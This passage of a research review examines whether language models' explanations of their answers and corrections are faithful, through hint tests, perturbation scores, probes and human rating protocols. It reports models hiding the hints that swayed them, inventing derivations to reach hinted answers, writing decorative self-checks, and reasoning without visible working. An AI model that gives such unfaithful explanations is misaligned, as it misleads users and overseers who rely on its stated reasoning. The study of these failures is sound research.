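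Even this advantage doesn't show that a model's explanation is based on a record of what it has just done. A model whose parameters give a lot of weight to age may also tend to write about age when asked for reasons. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour but still be, as Sarkar argues, just another output. Mayne and colleagues also randomised whether the answer or the explanation came first, so some explanations may have helped produce the answers they explained.

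Explanations misled every predictor in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and about 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 had followed its stated principle. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

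All the questions had two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues describe free text as an open problem, and most corrections are free text. Their measure is also an average over thousands of explanations, so a user can't tell from a 30% gain whether to believe a particular one.

### Corrections within a chain of thought

When a model writes "Wait, that's wrong" while reasoning, the remark comes before the final answer and could help cause it. It could also be just a phrase the model learned in training and writes after the answer is already settled.

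Most rechecking does not change the model's answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the successive answers models reached within long chains of thought. Most reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps from 314 responses that it had flagged as probably empty steps, and found that the model's preferred answer never changed during them.

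A real check can also leave the answer unchanged if it finds no errors. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* responds that real checking would have led to at least a few revisions. That is a fair point, but it applies only to steps the paper had already flagged as suspect. A better test is to tamper with the check and see whether the model's answer changes.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test one sentence of the chain of thought at a time. They cut off the chain right after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives its original answer. Then they change the sentence's numbers by up to 3, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers, and record the probability again. A large difference means that the answer depended on the sentence.

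A genuine check can fail this test. If the earlier steps already support the right answer, the model may get there even with a spoiled check. The researchers therefore repeat the comparison after spoiling the numbers in all the earlier steps, to find out whether the check can support the answer by itself. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. Here is an invented example for a sentence that checks a sum:

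| Earlier steps | Probability with the check intact | Probability with the check spoiled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Spoiled | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.50) / 2, or about 0.26. The check can correct the answer when the earlier work is wrong, though the first row alone would suggest that it did nothing. If all four probabilities depended only on the earlier steps, the score would be 0, and Zhao and colleagues would call the check "decorative".

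They tested three small open models on competition mathematics. Most sentences had little effect. For the Qwen model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of sentences scored above 0.7.

About 12% of the sentences in which Qwen checked its own work scored below 0.005, as did about 21% of those in which Nemotron did. In one example, a model found that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute", and recalculated the value to be more accurate, but got 4.14 again. Each sentence of this second calculation scored below 0.005.

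The 0.005 cutoff is strict, so some of the other 88% or 79% of checks may not have been genuine. In a separate analysis of Nemotron, Zhao and colleagues found signs that the model treated sentences scoring below 0.03 much like those scoring zero.

They also tried to make the models use the checks that the models had ignored. They corrupted the earlier steps so that the model gave a wrong answer, even though the text included a correct check with the information needed to fix the error. Then they shifted the model's activations during the check towards the pattern typical of high-scoring sentences. At best, this restored the right answer in 52% of cases.

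Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate. It may miss some causal paths, and they lacked the computing power to test larger models. It is likely to miss one path that matters particularly for corrections. The researchers read off the answer immediately after each sentence, before a remark such as "Wait, that's wrong" can lead to the new calculation that would normally follow. The remark could therefore score close to zero even if the model would never have recalculated without it.

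Even a high score shows only that a sentence affected the answer, not that the reason the sentence gives is the true one.

### Do models reconsider when they are unsure?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that changes of course in a chain of thought are genuine. They trained probes, small programs that read a model's activations, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. This let them compare the model's apparent confidence at each step with what it was writing.

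In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in one option throughout. These responses contained about 2 reconsiderations, realizations or backtracks per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. The paper's abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one is weak support for that claim.

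One response contains a genuine correction. Asked what a line of code outputs in Python 3, the model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same time. On a history question, by contrast, the model went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

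The timing was less regular across the whole set, and the researchers found no consistent pattern. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write that it was reconsidering after the probe had registered a shift, as if it were describing a change that had already happened. For GPT-OSS, the words tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers allowed between the words and the shift. A written correction may therefore be a sign that the model was uncertain but not the cause of its changed answer.

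### Six models explain their own misjudgments

A model's explanation can sound most insightful when the model admits a bias. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its writer: a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female or a 45-year-old male. The answers went against stereotype. The teenager wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey.

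In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true writers and asked the model what had led it to its choices, right or wrong. Lee counted how many of these explanations contained a word beginning with "stereotyp-". The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the models received no information about where the texts came from.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
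|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would get a third of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping far more often than any other model, but was the least accurate and the most confident. It matched the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials. Lee calls it the model "most governed by" the bias it fluently described, and concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as an account of the process.

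The first half of that is a useful warning, because a reader could easily take a frank, detailed confession as a sign of good judgment. The second half doesn't follow. DeepSeek V4 probably did stereotype the writers, so its confession may well have been true. But even a true confession isn't evidence of self-knowledge here, because anyone who learns that a teenager wrote the formal answer, and that the model had assigned it to an adult, can guess what went wrong.

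The link between confession and bias also rests on a single model. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as that model but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. DeepSeek V4 also made many more mistakes than Claude Fable 5, which gave it many more occasions for confession.

Lee also notes that the study used only three texts, all on one topic, and that no people attempted the task for comparison. The word count doesn't distinguish self-criticism from other mentions of stereotypes. Each session was separate, so no model could apply what it had said in an earlier one. Lee suggests presenting the texts again in the same session, in a new order, to see whether the diagnosis changes the model's behaviour. This would come closer to testing the explanation of a correction, since the models in the study explained their errors but never had to correct them.

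### Reversals without words

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its activations through the same layers repeatedly. It was trained to answer after any number of passes, so the researchers could read its current answer after each of 30 passes.

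On a question about how starfish are classified, the model first leaned towards "fish", then switched to the right answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. They found reversals in 32% of instances across 260 multiple-choice questions.

In 72% of reversals, more than chance would predict, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, such as "fish" for a question about starfish. The paper puts chance at 25%, but its breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so a third is a fairer baseline. The new answer was right in 52% of reversals, so the model often switched to another wrong one.

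These reversals came with no stated reason to check. If a user then asked this model why it had chosen "echinoderm" and it replied that it had first considered "fish", a researcher could check that claim against the 30 readings, but the readings wouldn't show why it had switched. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for those that earlier models could solve this way.

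### Which claims about the process can be tested

The easiest claims to test are those about what the model would do in other cases. If it changed *ein* to *einen* because *Termin* is masculine, it should treat other nouns according to their gender. An evaluator could invent a noun, *Flumpf*, tell the model that it is masculine, and ask for a correction of *Ich möchte kaufen ein Flumpf*. The model should write *einen Flumpf*, but keep *ein* if told that the noun is neuter. Because the noun is invented, the model cannot be repeating a memorized phrase. This test requires only access to a chatbot and is a small version of what Mayne and colleagues did.

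An evaluator who can edit the chain of thought and read the model's probabilities can test claims that a particular step mattered, such as "I caught the mistake when I checked my work". In practice this usually requires an open model. Testing claims about which answer the model favoured first requires access to its activations, and so far the methods work best when there are only a few possible answers.

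Nobody can yet confirm that a particular reason produced a particular word in a given answer. A model that passes the *Flumpf* test has something like the rule about masculine nouns, but it may still have written *einen Termin machen* because the phrase is common. Both causes may have been at work, each strong enough by itself. Removing either one would then leave *einen* in place, and a simple test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Zhao and colleagues designed their second comparison for this problem, but it works on sentences in a chain of thought, which an evaluator can spoil one at a time. It is much harder to separate a rule from a habit when both are stored in the same parameters.

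An evaluator who has only the learner's sentence, the correction and the explanation should therefore mark a causal "because" as untested.

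## Whether an unmentioned cause makes an explanation false or only incomplete

Suppose a learner asks a model to check *Ich möchte einen Termin machen*, and the model leaves the sentence unchanged. The learner asks again in a new conversation and adds, "My teacher prefers *vereinbaren*." This time the model changes *machen* to *vereinbaren*, another verb for making an appointment, and explains, "*Vereinbaren* is more formal." The explanation is true about German and about the edit, but it omits the teacher's preference, which caused the change. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of omission makes an explanation unfaithful or only incomplete.

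### The planted-hint test

The example follows a common test. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of switched answers for which it does. The researcher knows one cause of the switched answer because they planted it, whereas normally nobody knows what caused an answer.

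Some answers would have changed even without the hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by using only questions that the model first answers correctly and hints that suggest a wrong answer. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer always came in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put suggested answers in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in about 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1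 did so in about 39%.

Acknowledgement rates in later tests vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the six kinds of hint Chen and colleagues had used, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) found rates of only 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma 4 12B. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length score higher than others. None of these tests covers the strongest current models.

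### The case that silence is unfaithful

Given the same facts without the hint, the model chose a different answer. When it cites those facts as its reasons for the hinted answer, it misdescribes how it reached that answer. Barez and colleagues call such explanations "actively misleading".

Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4. The derivation omits the hint and is also a false account of how the model reached its answer.

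Barez and colleagues also argue from definition. They consider an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It doesn't have to report every internal computation, but a hint that changes the answer is plainly an important factor. On this view, an explanation that omits such a hint is unfaithful because it is incomplete.

Some evidence suggests that an explanation misleads when it leaves out a cause. Luo and colleagues ran Mayne and colleagues' prediction test on questions where a hint had swayed the model. Explanations usually improve the predictor's guesses, but here they made them worse. The normalized gain was −8% for Qwen3.5-9B and −19% for Gemma 4 12B, although only the Gemma result is clearly below zero.

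Models also seem able to put hints into words, so inability probably doesn't explain why they leave them out. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they then wrote for the user. A keyword count is crude, and final answers are shorter than the reasoning. Still, a user who reads only the final answer will often miss a cause that the model had already written down.

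### The reply of Zaman and Srivastava

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a response to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across a large network, and any account in ordinary language has to leave most of it out. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately. They argue that omitting the hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful, without claiming that every chain of thought is faithful.

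They began by repeating the hint test on three small models, with three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. The Professor hint is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, A. The Metadata hint places the answer in XML tags, and the Black Squares hint marks it with black squares. In every combination, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in about 80% or more of the switched answers, and in nearly 100% for Metadata and Black Squares.

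They then ran two other tests on the silent cases. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20% of the silent cases passed in many settings, and about 60% did for Llama 3.2 3B with Black Squares on one set of questions. The other test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counts the chain as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without writing out its reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable cases passed for every hint and set of questions.

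Other results in the same paper are much less favourable. On one set of questions with the Professor hint, none of Gemma 3 4B's 83 silent cases passed either test. With the Metadata hint, only 1 of Llama 3.3 70B's 659 silent cases passed the three-dots test.

Even the favourable results don't show that the hint test was wrong, because the other two tests measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, not whether it disclosed what had influenced the reasoning. A model swayed by the professor might write a slanted argument for A and then follow it. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the three-dots test without revealing the professor's influence.

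The forgetting test also applies only when the model gives the hinted answer even without any written reasoning. Gemma 3 4B did so in 985 of the 1,497 silent cases with the Professor hint. In those cases the hint alone was enough to produce the answer, as one would expect if the written reasoning were a rationalization.

### One mention in sixteen attempts

Zaman and Srivastava also tried asking for an explanation repeatedly. They reason that if a model omits a hint only because explanations have to be selective, some of its attempts should mention the hint, but if the explanation is unfaithful, more attempts shouldn't help.

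They collected 128 responses to each hinted question. Let n be the number that switched to the hinted answer, and c the number of those that acknowledged the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k switched responses acknowledges it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n, so the fraction is the probability that all k are silent. The researchers average this probability over questions.

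With the Professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the Metadata and Black Squares hints, the small models' scores barely rose as k increased. The score for Qwen3 32B, a larger reasoning model, rose with k for all three hints, but most for the Professor hint.

A faithful@16 score can be high even when most explanations omit the hint. Suppose 64 responses switched and 8 of them acknowledged the hint. Faithful@16 would be 0.91, but seven out of eight users would receive an explanation that doesn't mention the hint. A user normally gets only one explanation, and if it omits the hint, it is incomplete even if the model would have mentioned the hint on another attempt.

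Zaman and Srivastava suggest that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight length limits. But faithful@k gives the model more attempts without allowing more length in each. If one attempt of ordinary length can mention the professor, the others probably had room to do so too. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also found that chains that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

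Errors by the LLM judge are another problem. On 100 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge's precision was 36% and its recall 31%. It wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 11% of the silent responses. The researchers consider such errors less important because their other tests concern responses that the judge called silent. For faithful@k, however, one false report among the k responses is enough to count as an acknowledgement. If the judge made this error independently on 11% of silent responses, it would report at least one acknowledgement in about 85% of sets of 16. The errors can't be spread that evenly, or the Metadata and Black Squares curves would have risen too, but false reports could have inflated the Professor curve.

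### What the flat curves mean

The flat curves for two of the three hints are evidence of unfaithfulness under the reasoning behind faithful@k. Zaman and Srivastava largely accept this conclusion. They regard the difference between hints as a strength of the measure, because a score that rose for every hint couldn't distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. They guess that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not a metadata tag or a pattern of squares.

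They also use the curves to answer the objection that faithful@k just picks out the model's occasional lucky attempts. They argue that random acknowledgements wouldn't produce a steady rise, and would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. Neither argument works. The chance of at least one acknowledgement can't fall as the number of attempts grows, so any model that ever acknowledges the hint will show a steady rise. Different acknowledgement rates are enough to explain the different curves. A model that acknowledges one kind of hint in 1 of 8 responses and another in 1 of 500 would score about 0.9 and 0.03 after 16 attempts. The second curve would look flat even though the model occasionally acknowledges that kind of hint.

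The explanation in terms of human recommendations may not hold for other models either. In Young's tests, hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people had an acknowledgement rate of 53.9%, the second lowest of the six kinds and lower than the rate for metadata hints.

Barez and colleagues reply to Zaman and Srivastava in one sentence, conceding that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but considering any notable amount of it dangerous. They may be right about the risk, but they don't answer whether omitting a cause is by itself unfaithful.

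### When the hint works through the reasoning

The most useful part of the reply separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. It can act directly, whatever the model writes, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava measure the routes with causal mediation analysis, which here means mixing prompts and chains of thought from different runs. They use only chains that don't mention the hint. The probabilities in this table are invented:

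| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.35 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.40 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

With the Professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on every set of questions, so a chain of thought written under the hint's influence could push the model towards the hinted answer even after the researchers removed the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the Metadata hint, and generally smaller with Black Squares. For Qwen3 32B with Metadata, the indirect effect was negative, which means its written reasoning pushed it away from the hinted answer.

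This result shows that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. If the hint changed the reasoning and the reasoning changed the answer, an explanation that reports only the reasoning is incomplete, because it gives a real cause of the answer but leaves out an earlier one. If the hint changed the answer directly and the stated reasons played no part, an explanation that presents those reasons as the cause is false.

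The indirect route can still do harm, though. In one of the researchers' examples, a hint led a model to reinterpret an electrical path as a physical path that had to be kept clear. The reasoning may have caused the answer, but it was bad, and a reader who knew about the hint would have had reason to check it more carefully.

### Definitions that separate the two failures

Luo and colleagues define soundness and completeness in terms of the concepts in a question, such as a job candidate's age or gender. An explanation is sound if every concept it names as an influence on the answer had an effect, and complete if it names every concept that had one. The hint test therefore detects incompleteness. Taken literally, this definition makes an explanation incomplete if it omits even a tiny influence. Barez and colleagues require only that an explanation mention the important influences.

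When Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B questions designed to elicit social bias, its explanations often understated or overstated a concept's influence. They counted 12 concepts whose influence was clearly greater than the explanations implied, and 25 whose influence was clearly smaller. They also tried to make the explanations complete without rewriting them, by removing every uncredited concept from the question and asking the model again so that its answer would fit the explanation. This reduced the number of concepts with clearly understated influence from 12 to 6.

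The approach builds on *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), which compares what a model's explanations imply influenced its answers with what did influence them. The researchers measure a concept's causal effect by changing or removing the concept and measuring how far the model's distribution of answers shifts. The concept's explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a cause. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects and ranges from −1 to 1.

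One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One man asked for help with the measurements, and the other checked the oven. The models had to say who was "generally incompetent" and could answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: implied effect | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
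| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly mattered, and never mentioned their wealth, which mattered most. They were therefore both unsound and incomplete, and scored −0.34. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.72, although they almost never mentioned wealth either. The score is a correlation, which doesn't separate unsoundness from incompleteness, so explanations can score well despite a serious omission. The scores for single questions are also very uncertain, and both models are now old.

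Matton and colleagues justify counting omissions by saying that explanations "imply by omission" that other factors had no influence. Whether a reader draws that conclusion depends on the explanation. Someone who reads a long comparison of two job candidates that never mentions gender will probably assume that gender played no part. They would have much less reason to assume this from a one-line explanation.

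Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three properties of a chain of thought without reference to any particular hint. P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer.

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
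- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues treat an unmentioned hint as a typical failure of completeness. That fits their main example, in which the answer switches but the chain stays almost the same, but not cases where a hint changes the answer by changing the reasoning. If the teacher's remark leads the model to write, "*Vereinbaren* is more formal, so I'll use that," the chain determines the answer without any further effect from the prompt. The chain is then complete by this definition, but not by Luo and colleagues', because it never mentions the remark.

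For the same reason, the three properties aren't fully independent, contrary to the paper's claim. I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so a chain that fully determines the answer is automatically complete.

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models that had acknowledged hints in 89.4% and 54.3% of switched answers. Most of the measures ranked the models in the same order as these rates, but one measure of necessity reversed the order. This check can't help settle whether an unmentioned hint makes an explanation false or only incomplete, because it uses acknowledgement of the hint as its standard of faithfulness.

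### Omissions that nobody planted

A hint test can find only the omission the researcher planned for. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, propose a test that doesn't need a planted cause. They ask whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to account for the model's output. This sense of "sufficient" is closer to Jia and colleagues' completeness than to their sufficiency.

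In the procedure Nguyen and colleagues describe, the model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives the explanation and invents other inputs to which the same explanation could apply. Finally, it answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the new outputs with the original. If they differ, something the explanation left out must have mattered.

In the German example, the model would generate other requests that fit "*Vereinbaren* is more formal." Most of them probably wouldn't include a teacher's opinion, so the model would not change *machen* and the explanation would fail. But if every learner who used the model quoted a teacher who preferred *vereinbaren*, the same explanation would pass. Nguyen and colleagues prove that any explanation that allows different outputs can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another, so an evaluator has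 to specify the population. They found that models' explanations were generally insufficient, and that sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

### When an omission becomes a false statement

Whether an explanation that doesn't mention the teacher is false depends on what it claims and on what actually influenced the model. In the table, the teacher's remark is assumed to have influenced the model, and each explanation is judged only on what it claims about the cause.

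| Explanation | If formality also mattered | If formality played no part |
|---|---|---|
| "*Vereinbaren* is more formal." | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| "One reason I chose *vereinbaren* is that it's more formal." | Incomplete, but openly so | False |
| "I chose *vereinbaren* because it's more formal." | Incomplete, and misleading if the reader takes it as the whole reason | False |
| "I chose *vereinbaren* only because it's more formal." | False | False |

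The first explanation makes no claim about the cause. The last presents its list of reasons as complete, so omitting a cause makes it false. The plain "because" in the third row is the most common case and the hardest to judge. If the stated cause and the unmentioned one both mattered, that explanation can be a half-truth.

A hint test shows that the teacher's remark mattered but not whether formality did, so it can't by itself show which column applies. To test formality, the evaluator could keep the remark and tell the model that the sentence is for a text message to a friend. If the model still chooses *vereinbaren* and still gives the verb's greater formality as its reason, formality probably had little effect on the choice.

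The user's request can also make an omission more misleading. Luo and colleagues told their models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed and to decide on the evidence alone. When a hint swayed the models anyway, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged it in about 2% of cases and Gemma 4 12B in none. A user who gives such an instruction will reasonably assume that the model complied if its explanation cites only evidence.

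Sometimes a model leaves out the correction itself. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the right value, 13. The final answer is correct, but the chain contains a false value and no mention that the model replaced it.

The evaluator should mark an explanation incomplete if it omits a hint that influenced the correction. The evaluator should also mark it incorrect if it denies the hint's influence, presents its reasons as the only ones, or names as a cause something that further tests show had no effect.

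## Checking explanations by hand

If only one person rates whether explanations are correct and complete, nobody can tell from the ratings how much they depend on who made them. Researchers therefore usually have at least two people rate the same explanations separately and compare the results.

### A protocol for two raters

Before reading any explanations, the raters agree on a list of what an explanation of the correction must include. For the German sentence, a list for learners would contain the four reasons behind the three edits. Someone who knows the subject has to write a new list for every correction. If the list lacks an item, such as the rule about *machen*, the raters will accept explanations that lack it too.

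Agreeing on a standard is probably worth the time. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people judging patches for software bugs agreed little when working alone, and more when they shared a rubric written for the specific bug. A language model drafted each rubric and human experts refined it. This is quicker than writing one from scratch, but the experts may not notice what the draft leaves out.

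Next, one person splits the explanation into claims and writes out any causal link as a separate claim. This takes only minutes for a short explanation. But both raters label the resulting list, so neither will check a claim that this person misses.

Each rater then marks every claim as true, false or impossible to judge, and ticks off the listed items that the explanation covers, without seeing the other rater's labels. This step takes the most work. Nguyen Tung and colleagues had two experienced programmers label 1,756 explanations of bug fixes, using the developers' own fix, the bug report and the failing tests. They labelled each explanation as a whole, either correct or incorrect, and found 69.3% incorrect. Labelling every claim would take longer.

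A second rater mostly catches the first rater's careless mistakes. If each rater overlooks one false claim in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook only one in a hundred. In practice, a claim that sounds right to one rater often sounds right to the other, so both will overlook more than that.

Finally, the raters settle their disagreements. Yoshida and colleagues disagreed on 135 of 648 yes-or-no judgments about GPT-5's explanations and resolved them by discussion. Nguyen Tung and colleagues brought in a third, more experienced person whenever the two raters disagreed or one of them was unsure. This step takes little work because it covers only a fraction of the labels, but for the same reason it can't correct a mistake that both raters made. A confident rater may also talk a hesitant one out of the right answer. Any measure of agreement should therefore use the labels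 from before the discussion.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same number of each label but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

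*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The second row of the table shows a simulation with the same number of disagreements.

| Ratings | Both said yes | Both said no | Disagreed | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
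|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 52 | 1 | 7 | 88% | 86% | 0.18 |
| Simulated | 27 | 26 | 7 | 88% | 50% | 0.77 |

One vet passed 58 of the 60 eyes and the other passed 53. With so many passes, they would have agreed on 86% of the eyes by chance, so their actual agreement of 88% is only slightly better. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) explains that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one outcome is very common or when a rater strongly favours one label.

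Such a kappa reflects real disagreement about which eyes to fail. Of the eight eyes that at least one vet failed, both vets failed only one. Similarly, if nearly all the explanations in a study are correct, high agreement is weak evidence that the raters can recognize a false one. Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement for each label, which for the vets is 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

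Verbal labels for kappa values are less useful. Nguyen Tung and colleagues call their kappa of 0.78 "substantial", but it is "moderate" on a scale in their appendix.

### An audit of 420 explanations

Few studies report agreement on correctness and completeness separately. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) does so for explanations of how pieces of C and C++ code behave. The paper uses these explanations, which describe existing code rather than corrections, to help a program find security vulnerabilities.

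GPT-5.4 and an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, each explained 30 functions from seven angles, such as memory access and control flow. For example, one explanation of memory access described a function reading from an array without any visible check that the position is inside it. Two reviewers labelled each explanation correct, partial, incorrect or hallucinated. Separately, they recorded whether it covered all the important behaviour its prompt asked about.

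The reviewers agreed on 349 correctness labels (83.1%, kappa 0.501) and 356 completeness labels (84.8%, kappa 0.636). Both results overstate how often the reviewers agreed independently, because they had already reconsidered their disagreements using written guidelines.

Completeness was no harder to judge than correctness here, even though it requires a rater to notice what is missing. The number of labels on which the reviewers agreed differed by only seven between the two criteria. Most of the difference in kappa comes from chance agreement, which was about 66% for correctness and 58% for completeness. Chance agreement was higher for correctness because the reviewers labelled about four in five explanations "correct".

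The rating method probably also favoured agreement on completeness. Correctness had four possible labels, and a disagreement between "correct" and "partial" counted as much as one between "correct" and "hallucinated". Completeness was a yes-or-no question. Each prompt also named the behaviour to describe, which gave the reviewers nearly a ready-made list of what to look for. Raters who had to decide for themselves what an explanation should include would probably find completeness much harder to judge.

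The overall figures also combine two very different sets of explanations. One reviewer rated 205 of GPT-5.4's 210 explanations correct and the other 209, and they rated the rest partial, so they disagreed on at most six. At least 65 of the 71 disagreements were therefore about DeepSeek's explanations, on which the reviewers agreed less than 70% of the time. One reviewer rated 44 of DeepSeek's explanations incorrect or hallucinated, and the other only 15. Kappa still works out lower for GPT-5.4 (at most 0.33) than for DeepSeek (a little over 0.4), even though the reviewers agreed on at least 97% of the labels for GPT-5.4's explanations.

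All 420 explanations concern the same 30 functions, so a reviewer who misunderstood one function could get 14 correctness labels wrong.

### One reference explanation is not enough

*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* found that comparing each explanation with a reference explanation that an expert has written or approved badly underestimates completeness, though it could save raters time. One of its school science questions asks what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor allows a process to happen. A model's explanation was that tree roots reduce erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This is a good explanation, but it shares no facts with the reference, so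 the automatic comparison rated it neither relevant nor complete.

The researchers collected explanations from three models for 50 questions. One researcher judged whether each explanation led from the question to the answer without a significant gap, then compared these judgments with a science teacher's. The two agreed on 89% of completeness judgments and 88% of judgments about whether a fact was relevant. The automatic comparison counted an explanation as complete if it contained every important fact in the reference.

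| Type of model | Complete by comparison with the reference | Complete by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text | 10% | 44% |
| Ranks facts from a database | 36% | 72% |
| Fills in fixed patterns of facts | 21% | 44% |

The comparison lowered every model's score and made the pattern-filling model look twice as good as the text generator, although the two were equally good when judged by hand.

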